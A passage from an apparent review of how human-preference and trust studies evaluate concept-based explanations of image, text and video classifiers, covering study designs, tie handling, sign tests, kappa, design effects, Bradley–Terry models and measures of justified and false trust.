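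Sparsity made little difference. The label-free model did about as well as its dense version, although the researchers had expected the sparse version to win. They suggest this is because workers couldn't see how much of the decision the five names accounted for. The evidence for the ordinary network, ResNet-50, is indirect. No worker compared its sparse and dense versions with each other, but both lost to the label-free model by similar margins.

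#### What the workers were responding to

Workers also said why they preferred a list, and could give several reasons. They chose "more relevant to the image" about 80% of the time, "more relevant to prediction" 60% of the time, and "more informative" around 30% of the time. The most common reason therefore didn't involve the classifier. In a photograph of an orange in a bowl on a table, "a bowl" and "a table" are highly relevant to the image, but they are poor reasons to predict "orange". Some workers may have chosen the list that described the picture better.

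The label-free model's vocabulary also gave it an advantage. Because its concepts came from GPT-3's lists for each class, many were good reasons for some class before the model had learned anything. The researchers had also removed names that were too close to the classes themselves, which are little use as reasons. When they left out these filters on a smaller dataset, the three largest weights for "automobile" were for "cars", "car" and "a car".

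A concept bottleneck is meant to make the classifier use concepts that people find sensible, so none of this is a flaw in the model. But a 65% preference doesn't show how much is due to the vocabulary and how much to the weights the model learned. To separate the two, a better comparison would be a list of five concepts picked at random from those GPT-3 had suggested for the predicted class. If workers liked that list just as much, the preference would be little evidence about the individual decision.

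GPT-3's suggestions also vary from one run to the next. When Oikarinen and colleagues generated the concepts again and trained a new model, its accuracy was almost the same (71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95%). The explanations for the same photograph could be quite different, though the researchers considered both sets of concepts relevant. The same prediction can have several reasonable explanations, and each may describe a different classifier.

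### The same questions about text

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapted both tasks to text classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT for typical features of each class, such as "Rude staff" for negative reviews of businesses on Yelp. A separate model scored how similar each text was to each of these concepts, and they trained the concept layer to predict these scores.

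The scores were often wrong, so the researchers corrected them before training. They set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had suggested the concept for a class other than the text's true one. A negative review could then have only negative concepts as its targets. This made the classifier more accurate. It also made the explanations likely to match the predictions, since a review the classifier labels negative will tend to get a list of complaints.

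The concepts in an explanation may not be the reviewer's complaints. One customer was angry that a $25 haircut now cost $32. The explanation listed "Excessive fees", which fits, but also "Excessive ads" and "No valet service". For a favourable review of a circus show, it included "Engaging podcasts" and "Thorough examinations". These concepts suit the class much better than the text.

Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by showing crowd workers a text, the prediction and two lists of the five concepts that contributed most. The workers chose one of five options, from "model 1 is clearly better" to "model 2 is clearly better", with "equally good" in the middle. Three workers answered each question.

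The workers also rated their agreement with each explanation from 1 to 5, and Sun and colleagues used these ratings to filter the answers. Workers who preferred one explanation had to have rated it at least as high as the other, and those who chose "equally good" had to have rated both the same. This check is more careful than searching for contradictory reasons because it applies to every option.

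Workers preferred the new model's explanation about half the time, rating it clearly better in roughly 28% of answers and slightly better in 22%. In the other half, they rated the two explanations as tied or preferred the opponent's. The study was also small. According to the appendix, it used five texts from each of four datasets, which would give 60 answers before filtering.

It is hard to tell how good this result is because the paper gives two different descriptions of the comparison method. In the main text, it is a combination of two earlier methods for building concept bottlenecks for text, but in the appendix, it is a baseline that picks explanations at random from the same set of concepts.

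The sample question in the appendix looks like the random version. Both models predicted "negative", but one explanation includes "Poor customer service" and "Rude staff", while the other includes "Excellent odor removal" and "Clean and inviting ambiance". Almost anyone who read the question carefully would choose the first. A preference in only half of the answers would be a weak result if all the opposing explanations were random, but a more impressive one if they were credible.

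#### What "contribution faithfulness" measures

Sun and colleagues call this task "contribution faithfulness". The contributions describe the final layer exactly, but the workers never saw the activations or weights behind them. They saw five names and decided whether these were good reasons. In the same passage, Sun and colleagues say the task evaluates whether the units make "reasonable contributions" to the predictions, which is a more accurate description because the task measures reasonableness. Whether the workers' preferences can be evidence of faithfulness at all is a separate question.

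Sun and colleagues asked workers to rate how well a concept's name fitted the texts that activated it most, a task they call "activation faithfulness". This is closer to a test of accuracy, since a badly fitting name misdescribes the unit. The mean rating was 4.12 for the new model and 2.75 for the comparison model, although both scored 3.47 on film reviews. They tested only the five most active concepts in each dataset, whereas the label-free study covered all 4,505.

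The paper's introduction presents this as a rating 1.5 times higher for faithfulness. That ratio isn't meaningful, because the scale starts at 1. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4, the means would be 3.12 and 1.75, and the ratio would be about 1.8.

### Comparing explanations of video

Words are less useful for explaining how a classifier interprets movement. *TraCE* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) names the concepts for objects and scenes but not those for motion. The method follows points from frame to frame through a collection of videos and groups similar paths. Each group is a motion concept, which people see as a path drawn over the video.

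Lee and colleagues first tested these explanations on classifiers that recognise actions. They asked 50 people which of two explanations better helped them understand why the model had predicted an action. At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over a method that describes motion in words and over one that uses sequences of human poses. About 78% favoured it over a third method, which combines concept names with heatmaps. The videos came from collections chosen for their emphasis on motion, which suits TraCE, and the heatmaps looked quite different from TraCE's drawn paths.

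Another study of 50 people, this time on models that answer questions about videos, had tighter controls. Each participant saw a video, a question, the possible answers, the model's answer and two explanations with the same format and number of concepts. The researchers used only cases in which both models had given the same correct answer, and they hid the names of the methods. Participants answered "Which explanation better helps you understand why the model chose its answer?"

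Each participant judged five comparisons against explanations that used motion concepts in words and five against explanations that used pose sequences. This gave 250 ratings for each type of comparison.

| Rating of TraCE's explanation | Compared with motion in words | Compared with pose sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 49.2% | 66.8% |
| Slightly better | 21.2% | 18.8% |
| About the same | 10.0% | 9.2% |
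| Slightly worse | 13.6% | 4.0% |
| Much worse | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Total preferring TraCE | 70.4% | 85.6% |

People clearly preferred TraCE, and most of those who did thought it much better. Neither the answer nor the number of concepts can explain this preference, because both explanations had the same answer and the same number of concepts. The margins were smaller than in the action study, but the tighter controls may not be the reason, because the competing explanations and some of the videos were also different.

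However, the participants said which explanation helped them understand, not which was more reasonable, and the two can differ. For example, "a person" may be a good reason to answer that someone is doing pull-ups, but it explains very little. The study also did not test whether participants understood the model, so Lee and colleagues describe the result as perceived helpfulness.

They also included a control that would have improved the other studies of concepts. In a separate task, participants watched four clips and rated how well a concept matched the motion in them. In some questions, the researchers replaced the concept with a random one from the same method. TraCE's mean rating fell from 4.22 to 2.67 with random concepts, which is good evidence that people were attending to the concepts' content. The rating for concepts in words fell from 2.27 to 1.86. For pose sequences, the rating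 was 2.52 with the right concept and 2.55 with a random one, so participants apparently couldn't tell the difference.

Lee and colleagues think this is because the poses in simple, repetitive actions look alike. Whatever the cause, it makes beating pose sequences less impressive. The same control would work for pairwise preferences. If people liked an explanation just as much after the researchers swapped in one from another video, they would be responding to its style rather than its reasons.

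### What each comparison holds constant

A preference can only reflect a difference between the two explanations, so what it can mean depends on the study's controls. The table uses the question-answering study for TraCE.

| Study | What raters judged | The same on both sides | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strout and colleagues | Which sentences better support the classification | Review, correct classification, number of sentences | Choice of sentences and their length |
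| Ji and colleagues | Which sentence is more reasonable | Statement to be explained | Content, wording and length |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | Which list is more reasonable | Image, correct prediction, number of names | Vocabulary, naming method, share of the decision covered |
| Sun and colleagues | Which explanation is better | Text, number of names | Choice of concepts and how well they suit the class |
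| Lee and colleagues | Which explanation helps more | Video, question, correct answer, number of concepts, format | Kind of concept and share of the decision covered |

Most of these designs fix the number of concepts shown, so people can't prefer a method just because it lists more. But five concepts can account for most of one decision and almost none of another. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by showing how much of the decision each list leaves out, or by listing enough concepts for each method to account for the same share of the decision.

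Vocabulary is harder to control. If two models use different sets of concepts, raters can't avoid judging the sets as well as what each model chose from them. Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison of the sparse and dense versions of their own model comes closest to controlling for this, because both versions use the same concepts. It was also the comparison in which raters had almost no preference.

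Three of the studies left out all wrong predictions. This stops raters from marking down an explanation because the answer is wrong, but it also means the results apply only to correct predictions. Strout and colleagues looked briefly at the excluded reviews that both classifiers got wrong. The classifier trained on people's marks tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong answer. The other classifier, which had done worse in the main comparison, more often highlighted sentences that pointed to the right one.

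The study had too few cases to be sure of this pattern. If it is real, the kind of explanation that people found better for correct predictions would also have been the most convincing for wrong ones, and the kind they liked less would have given readers more reason to doubt the wrong answers.

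## How much a preference result shows: raters, examples and statistics

In 70.4% of 250 ratings in the question-answering study of TraCE, people preferred its explanations to those of a rival that describes motion in words. That figure depends on the explanations, but also on the researchers' choice of raters, examples, wording and rival, and on how they counted the answers.

### Who answers, and about what

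Most raters in these studies are lay people who work online for small payments. Lee and colleagues recruited 50 adults for their study of action recognition through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. They paid each person £9 for 57 questions, which took about 27 minutes and included two attention checks. Workers in the label-free bottleneck study earned eight cents per comparison. Only those with a strong record could take part, but many of the answers were still careless.

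Careless answers usually make a preference look weaker. On a scale with five options, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", someone who clicks at random favours A 40% of the time, because two of the five options favour A. If 80% of careful answers favour A but 30% of all answers are random clicks, only 68% of all answers will favour A.

Preference results also depend on what the raters know. Most people can judge whether "bed" is a good reason for "bedroom", but few know which wing markings identify a flycatcher. The computer science students who judged SelfExplain's phrases probably knew that classifiers learn odd patterns, so they may have accepted reasons that other people would have rejected.

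Researchers often show raters only predictions that every model got right. These examples are easier than usual, since a photograph that four classifiers all recognise is probably typical. The selection depends most on the weakest model. If researchers add a classifier that recognises only uncluttered close-ups, every comparison in the study, including those between the other models, will use only such images.

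The number of concepts shown can also change the result. Lee and colleagues showed the top three in their action study, while both bottleneck studies showed five. If raters reject 13.5% of names, as in the label-free study, a random list of three will include at least one rejected name 35% of the time, and a list of ten 77% of the time. A method with a few badly named concepts may therefore do well with short lists and poorly with long ones.

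Position bias is easier to control. If 10% of raters always choose the explanation on the left and the rest are evenly split, a method that always appears on the left will get 55% of the votes. Lee and colleagues assigned the sides at random in the action study, so that this habit would not favour either method.

The order of tasks can also affect the results. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged computer-generated gestures both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. Those who rated first preferred comparing, but those who compared first had no reliable preference between the two methods. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016) tested three ways of rating paintings and gave each of the six possible orders to 100 people to measure this effect.

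### What the question is, and what the rival is

Raters' answers also depend on how the question is worded, as a study of film recommendations illustrates. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) gave 326 people three recommendations each. Most participants also got explanations from a language model, based on the recommender's internal calculations, films the person had liked, or both.

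Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about each explanation. Ratings of the three kinds of explanation differed significantly on five statements, including those about satisfaction and about understanding why the system had recommended the film. Ratings did not differ significantly on the other two, which were about trust and about whether the explanation made people more likely to watch the film. If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have reported no significant difference.

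Any method looks good against a weak baseline, so it helps to include a random explanation as a floor. The random concepts should come from the same vocabulary and appear in the same format, so that only the choice of concepts differs. A floor is also needed for rating scales, because the lowest score people give is rarely 1. In the TraCE study, even random pose sequences averaged 2.55 out of 5.

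### Whether to ask for a comparison at all

Manderlier and colleagues avoided comparisons because, they argue, asking people to compare explanations implies that some must be better than others, which makes it harder to tell whether an explanation improves understanding or trust. Three groups of participants therefore each saw only one kind of explanation, and a fourth group saw recommendations without any.

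The median answer was 4 out of 5 for every question in every group, and all the significant differences between explanations were small or negligible. A direct comparison might still have produced a clear winner, but it would not have shown that people liked all three explanations.

The usual argument for asking people to compare items instead of rating them is that people use rating scales differently. One person might give a 5 to anything acceptable while another never gives a 5. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) notes that scales can vary substantially between people, and within one person from day to day, even after careful training. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a paper on evaluating chatbots, makes a similar point. Raters comparing two items only have to decide between them, without keeping a consistent standard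 across all the items they judge.

The gesture study provides some evidence for this reply. Raters agreed more when they compared gestures than when they rated them, and they took 25 seconds per comparison instead of 31. But the two methods' rankings of the gestures correlated only moderately, so the choice between rating and comparing can affect which system ranks higher.

In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), people rated sensations that ultrasound produced on the skin, then compared them in pairs. The comparisons separated sensations that the ratings had not, and sometimes ranked them in the opposite order from the ratings. The researchers concluded that comparisons bring out subtle differences that a rating scale misses. But the results could also arise if a request to compare implies that there is a difference, which might lead people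 to report differences they would not otherwise have noticed or cared about.

A question that implies a difference encourages raters to choose a side, but doesn't favour either one. If they have no real preference and the researchers randomise the positions, their choices should split roughly evenly. In the label-free study, raters chose the sparse and dense versions of the same model nearly equally often. A lopsided result therefore still suggests that raters noticed something, but it may exaggerate how much the difference matters to them.

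Researchers could measure this effect by including a few pairs in which both explanations come from the same method. If raters often call one of them "much better", that answer is weaker evidence in the rest of the study that one method is better than the other.

### Ties and the sign test

When raters can choose "about the same", researchers have to decide what to do with those answers. Lee and colleagues report the share of all ratings that favoured TraCE, which counts ties against it. Their figures work out at 176 wins, 25 ties and 49 losses against motion in words, and 214 wins, 23 ties and 13 losses against pose sequences. Other ways of counting give higher shares:

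| Treatment of ties | Share for TraCE against motion in words | Share for TraCE against pose sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Count as not preferring TraCE | 70.4% | 85.6% |
| Count half for each side | 75.4% | 90.2% |
| Leave out | 78.2% | 94.3% |

There are several valid ways to count ties, so a reader needs to know which one a paper uses. When there are many ties, a method can beat its rival and still win fewer than half of all comparisons. For example, Ji and colleagues' system won 40% of its comparisons with GPT-2 on reasonability, but 60% of those that were not ties.

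Researchers can use a sign test to check whether a preference might be due to chance. The test leaves out ties and assumes that wins and losses are equally likely. For w wins in n comparisons, where w is more than half of n, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction is:

p = 2 × [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] ÷ 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. With 8 wins and 2 losses, the sum is 45 + 10 + 1 = 56, and p is 2 × 56 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.11. If raters had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 11% of the time.

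The sign test also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Ji and colleagues had five annotators judge the same 100 pairs, and report p-values below 0.005 for all their comparisons. For reasonability against GPT-2, 500 separate judgements would give 200 wins and 135 losses, with a p-value of about 0.0005. If each pair counted only once, there would be 40 wins and 27 losses, and the p-value would be about 0.14. The reported result therefore makes sense only if they treated all 500 judgements as independent. The more similar the five annotators' judgements are, the less evidence the extra judgements add.

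### Measuring agreement

To calculate Fleiss' kappa, the researcher first counts, for each item, the pairs of raters who gave the same answer. Five raters form ten pairs. If three of them choose "win", one chooses "tie" and one chooses "lose", only three of the ten pairs agree, so agreement on that item is 0.3. The researcher averages this over all items and compares it with the agreement expected by chance:

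chance agreement = the sum of the squared shares of each answer

kappa = (average agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Ji and colleagues report a kappa of 0.429 for reasonability and 0.245 for fluency, and conclude that annotators differed in their preferences about fluency. The shares of each answer suggest another explanation for the lower fluency kappa.

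Against GPT-2, the answers on reasonability were 40% wins, 33% ties and 27% losses, so annotators would agree 34% of the time by chance. The answers on fluency were 20% wins, 70% ties and 10% losses, so chance agreement is 54%. If the published kappas apply to this comparison, pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 62% of the time on reasonability and 65% on fluency, so they may have agreed just as often about fluency. Kappa was lower for fluency because most answers were ties, which made agreement by chance more likely.

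Agreement also depends on which pairs researchers show the raters. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people decided which of two captions better matched an image. On average, two raters gave the same answer 95% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, the version for two raters, was 0.85. The paper attributes this partly to large differences in quality within many pairs. A study of explanations could get a similarly high kappa by comparing sensible lists with absurd ones.

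Raters may have different tastes in explanations, so low agreement does not necessarily mean that they were careless. If five raters almost always agree, asking all five provides little more information than asking one.

### Repeated raters and shared examples

The design effect measures how much repetition of this kind increases the uncertainty of a result. If each person gives m ratings, and any two ratings by the same person have a correlation of r, then:

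design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. The margin of error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

The same formula works when several people judge the same item. Ji and colleagues had five judgements per pair, and their kappa of 0.429 is a rough estimate of the correlation. The design effect is then about 2.7, which raises the p-value for reasonability from 0.0005 to about 0.03. This is still some evidence of a preference, but much weaker. This correction ignores that all the judgements came from the same five people.

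For TraCE's 70.4%, the simple margin of error at the 95% level is:

1.96 × √(0.704 × 0.296 ÷ 250) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

This assumes 250 independent ratings, but 50 people each gave five ratings for this rival, and someone who likes drawn paths in one video will probably like them in the next. Lee and colleagues do not report the correlation between a person's ratings. If we assume it is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 and the margin is 7.6 points.

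People who judge the same videos add further dependence, because a video in which TraCE's paths happen to look especially clear will win many votes at once. If no one judges the same video twice, the two sources of dependence add up:

design effect = 1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation within people + (ratings per video − 1) × correlation within videos

Suppose the 250 ratings covered only ten videos, with 25 ratings each and a correlation of 0.1 within videos. The design effect would be 1 + 0.8 + 2.4 = 4.2.

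| Assumption | Effective number of ratings | Margin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings are independent | 250 | 5.7 points | 64.7–76.1% |
| Five per person, correlation 0.2 | 139 | 7.6 points | 62.8–78.0% |
| The same, plus ten shared videos with correlation 0.1 | 60 | 11.6 points | 58.8–82.0% |
| Five per person, correlation 1 | 50 | 12.7 points | 57.7–83.1% |

The last row shows the worst case for repeated raters, where each person gives the same answer all five times. Even then, the range stays above 50%, so it is fairly safe to say that most ratings from similar people would favour TraCE. The size of the preference is less certain. In the row with shared videos, a weak correlation within videos adds more to the margin than the correlation within people does, because each video has 25 ratings and each person gave only five. Recruiting more people to judge the same ten videos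 would not remove this extra uncertainty.

Smaller effects are more likely to lose significance when the analysis accounts for correlation between ratings from the same person. Manderlier and colleagues state that random assignment to groups guaranteed independent observations, but each participant evaluated three recommendations. If their tests treated these evaluations as separate, a correlation of 0.2 between a participant's evaluations would make the variance of each group's mean 1.4 times what the tests assumed (a design effect of 1.4). The differences on the two statements about transparency (p = 0.041 and p = 0.027) would then no longer be significant at the 5% level, but the differences in satisfaction and in how useful people found the explanations for judging a film would be.

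### Combining comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model

Comparing every method with every other takes a lot of work. Three methods need three comparisons, but ten need 45, as in the study of paintings. The Bradley–Terry model reduces the work by giving each method a single strength, which researchers estimate from the comparisons they have. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

probability that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

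The difference a − b is therefore the log-odds that A wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For TraCE and its two rivals:

- against motion in words: ln(0.704 ÷ 0.296) = 0.87
- against pose sequences: ln(0.856 ÷ 0.144) = 1.78

Motion in words is 0.87 below TraCE, and pose sequences are 1.78 below it. The gap between these two methods is about 0.92 before rounding. Under the model, the probability that motion in words would beat pose sequences is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.92), or about 71%.

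Given the margins of error in both shares, this prediction could range from roughly 62% to 80%, even if all 500 ratings were independent. These figures also count ties as losses for TraCE. The prediction rises to 75% if each tie counts as half a win for each side, and to 82% if ties are left out.

The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong, because it assumes that preferences are transitive. If most raters prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most should prefer A to C. Group preferences don't always follow this rule, even when each person's do. Suppose a third of raters rank three explanations A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The model would give all three explanations the same strength and predict an even split for every pair.

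Raters may also use different criteria for different pairs. Someone comparing TraCE with a written description might look at how precisely each conveys the movement. When comparing TraCE with a pose sequence, the same person might notice that TraCE also follows objects. Neither judgement predicts whether they would find a written description easier to understand than a pose sequence.

This problem may show up in Lee and colleagues' own results. When people rated how well single concepts matched video clips, pose sequences did slightly better than motion described in words, the opposite of the order that Bradley–Terry predicts. The task was different and pose sequences did no better than random ones, so the ratings don't refute the prediction, but they are a good reason to test it. Testing the model requires a direct comparison of pose sequences with motion described in words, because some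 set of strengths will always fit two results exactly.

### Why a preference share gives no absolute level

Bradley–Terry strengths are only relative. Adding 10 to every strength would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the strengths can't show whether three explanations are all excellent or all useless. A simple preference share has the same limitation. TraCE's 70.4% could have occurred whether both explanations helped people a great deal or were nearly worthless.

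Including random explanations in the comparisons would let researchers measure how far each method is from random. The 70.4% preference for TraCE over the rival with motion in words is compatible with very different distances. The model would predict that TraCE beats random explanations only 74% of the time if the rival beat them 55% of the time, but 96% of the time if the rival beat them 90% of the time.

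An explanation that people prefer to a random one may still not be good enough to be useful. To test that, researchers also need to ask about each explanation separately or include a group that gets no explanation. The ultrasound paper recommends combining ratings with comparisons, which would work here too. People could first rate a single explanation, before they know there is an alternative, and then compare explanations.

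### What a study should report

Most of this information would take up little space in a paper:

- **Raters:** how the researchers found them, what they knew about the subject and what they earned. If the researchers excluded anyone, they should give the results with and without those people, and say whether they chose the rule in advance.
- **Examples:** how the researchers selected the inputs, how many different ones they used, and how many they dropped because a model was wrong. Results for wrong predictions should appear separately.
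- **Display:** the exact question, the number of concepts, how much of each decision those concepts account for, and whether the researchers randomised the sides.
- **Counts:** wins, ties and losses for each rival, as numbers. Readers can then treat ties as they like and calculate a sign test themselves.
- **Repetition:** the number of ratings per person and per input, with a margin of error that allows for both. One way to get this margin is to recalculate the result many times from random samples of people and inputs.
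- **Agreement:** kappa for each comparison, along with the share of each answer.
- **Floor:** the result against a random explanation from the same vocabulary, and at least one rating that doesn't depend on a rival.

Publishing the individual answers, without names, would be better still. Other researchers could then estimate the correlations instead of assuming a value such as 0.2.

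## Trust: what raters report and what would warrant it

Rajagopal and colleagues asked 14 students how much trust each explanation instilled in them, but didn't specify what the students were supposed to trust. A student who answered 4 out of 5 may have believed that the classifier really based its prediction on the phrases, that the film review was favourable, or that the classifier was accurate in general.

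### What people might be trusting

Take the photograph of a furniture shop that a classifier labels "bedroom", with "bed" and "lamp" as its reasons. A viewer could trust three different things:

| Trust in | What the viewer believes | What the trust should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | "Bed" and "lamp" are the classifier's real reasons | Whether the list describes the classifier accurately |
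| The prediction | The photograph shows a bedroom | Whether this prediction is right |
| The model | The classifier is usually right about rooms | How often it is right on photographs like these |

Someone who notices the price tags might trust the explanation, reject the prediction and still think well of the classifier.

A viewer who files the photograph under "bedrooms" without checking it is relying on the classifier. The review *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives a similar example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions. People sometimes rely on a system they distrust, because their employer requires it or they have no time to check, so reliance is an imperfect measure of trust.

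### One question or several

Rajagopal and colleagues used a single trust question, following two earlier tests of explanations by Singh and colleagues in 2019 and Jin and colleagues in 2020. One question is quick to answer, so researchers can ask it after every explanation. Longer scales cover several aspects of trust. On the scale by Hoffman and colleagues, for example, people report whether they find the system predictable, can count on it and are wary of it.

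Longer scales are less noisy. The reliability of a scale is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the answers to any two questions have a correlation of r, then for k questions:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between questions is 0.4, a single question has a reliability of 0.4 and the average of eight has a reliability of 0.84. But if an attractive layout raises the answers to all eight, the average will reliably measure the effect of the layout.

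An average can also hide important differences. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) quotes Hoffman's argument that trust "is not a single state". Hoffman is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents well and equally sure that it will crash on long ones, so a middling score for overall trust would describe neither belief.

A scale with several questions may also fail to pick up the effect of an explanation. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), people played blackjack with advice from a model, then answered ten questions about the quality of its explanations. People who saw the concepts behind an accurate model's advice gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.74 from those who received the same model's advice with no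 explanation.

### Trust that depends on the model

Jacovi and colleagues define trust as the belief that a model will meet some contract, combined with a willingness to risk harm if it doesn't. The contract might be that the model is usually right, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. People can trust a model to meet one contract and not another, so researchers who ask about trust should specify which contract they mean.

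On this account, trust is warranted only if the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model and gives it an attractive interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface would trust it just as much if its predictions got worse. Their trust is unwarranted, even though the model is accurate and may never fail them.

Researchers can apply this definition by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. To test SelfExplain, a researcher could train a second classifier on partly wrong labels, generate explanations from it by the same method, and ask new students the trust question. If the ratings stayed the same, they would not reflect the classifier's quality. The experiment would also need groups who see no explanations, because people may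 notice on their own that the predictions have got worse.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust requires risk. If people can easily do the task themselves, or lose nothing when the model is wrong, asking them about trust measures neither their trust nor the model's trustworthiness. Most trust scores for concept-based explanations don't meet this condition. The students who rated SelfExplain could read the film reviews themselves and lost nothing when the model was wrong. Their ratings may still predict how they would feel about a classifier they depended on, but nobody has tested this.

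An explanation can produce warranted trust if the user understands how the model really reached its prediction and that process fits the user's idea of good reasoning. Ratings of reasonableness concern only this fit, so a high rating alone can't show that trust is warranted. Trust can also come from the model's record, as it does with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Good results on a representative test can therefore warrant trust in a model that offers no explanations.

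### Justified trust

Some researchers have replaced the trust question with a test of what people expect from the model. Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020), in *CoCoX*, explain an image classifier by the smallest set of concepts that would have to change for it to give a different answer. A goat might become a sheep if it gained wool and lost its beard and horns. The measure of trust that goes with these explanations is called justified trust, and a follow-up by Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), *CX-ToM*, defines it in two parts:

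justified positive trust = share of the images the model gets right on which the person expected it to be right

justified negative trust = share of the images the model gets wrong on which the person expected it to be wrong

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 images. One person expects success on 72 of those 80 and failure on 5 of the other 20, which gives 90% positive trust and 25% negative trust. Another person expects success every time and scores 100% and 0%. Combining the two measures into one overall percentage would give the second person the higher score, 80% to 77%, even though that person identified none of the model's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report the two measures separately.

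Justified trust is a clear improvement on a rating because it has a right answer, which also makes it closely related to forward simulation. But it doesn't show that trust is warranted in the causal sense. A person who knows that blurred photographs are hard for any classifier could predict many of the mistakes without learning anything from the explanations. Jacovi and colleagues similarly point out that in any test of prediction, people may predict correctly from a cue that won't be there next time.

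*CX-ToM* also asked people to rate their trust from 0 to 9. The ratings mostly agreed with justified trust, except for three types of heatmap. People who saw these heatmaps reported less trust than people who saw no explanation, but their justified-trust scores were no lower, so the heatmaps apparently reduced their trust in the model without making them worse at judging it.

### Why a mean score misleads

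An average trust score doesn't show whether people trust right predictions more than wrong ones. Suppose that without explanations people rate their trust in each prediction at 3 out of 5, and that half of the predictions are right. Method A raises trust by one point on every prediction, while Method B raises it on right predictions and lowers it on wrong ones.

| Invented ratings | No explanation | Method A | Method B |
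|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in right predictions | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Trust in wrong predictions | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Right minus wrong | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |

Only Method B helps people tell right predictions from wrong ones, even though Method A has a much higher mean rating and B appears to have no effect when judged by the mean. If individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people accept a prediction when they rate it above 3, then users of A accept 84% of both right and wrong predictions, while users of B accept 73% of the right ones and 27% of the wrong ones.

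A has the higher average whatever the mix of right and wrong predictions. B's average is 2.4 plus 1.2 times the share of right predictions, so even with a perfect classifier it would reach only 3.6. With a classifier that is right 94.6% of the time, as SelfExplain was on film reviews, A would score 4.0 and B about 3.5. Researchers who reported only these two averages would recommend A. A study that left out wrong predictions, as several preference studies did, could not detect B's advantage.

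### How convincing people find explanations of mistakes

*HIVE* reports the figures that a mean doesn't show. The researchers ran 19 studies, each with 50 crowd workers, using four methods for explaining image classifiers. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the picture to patches from training images. In one task, workers saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The class names were hidden so that workers couldn't simply recognise the bird or object and check the label.

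| Method and images | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

On bird photographs, workers believed correct predictions almost equally often with GradCAM and ProtoPNet, but they believed far more of the wrong predictions with GradCAM. A study that tested only correct predictions would have missed this difference.

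The researchers attribute people's frequent belief in mistakes to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already assumes. They had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and that group would have had no basis for judging. The study therefore shows that these explanations often failed to expose mistakes, but not that they made people more credulous. Some workers may also say "correct" when they are unsure.

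A harder task removed much of this problem. Workers saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. With GradCAM heatmaps on birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the classifier had been right. When it had been wrong, they succeeded 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Workers also overestimated their own understanding. They rated it 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but 3.5 once they saw their results.

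Named concepts, which none of these methods provides, might make some mistakes easier to spot, such as "sofa" listed for a picture without one.

### False trust in explanations by language models

Unlike most concept studies, a newer study of prose explanations included a no-explanation group and many wrong answers, and it paid participants for judging correctly. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer by DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

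Each of five groups of 25 people saw something different: the answer alone, the full reasoning, a summary of the reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
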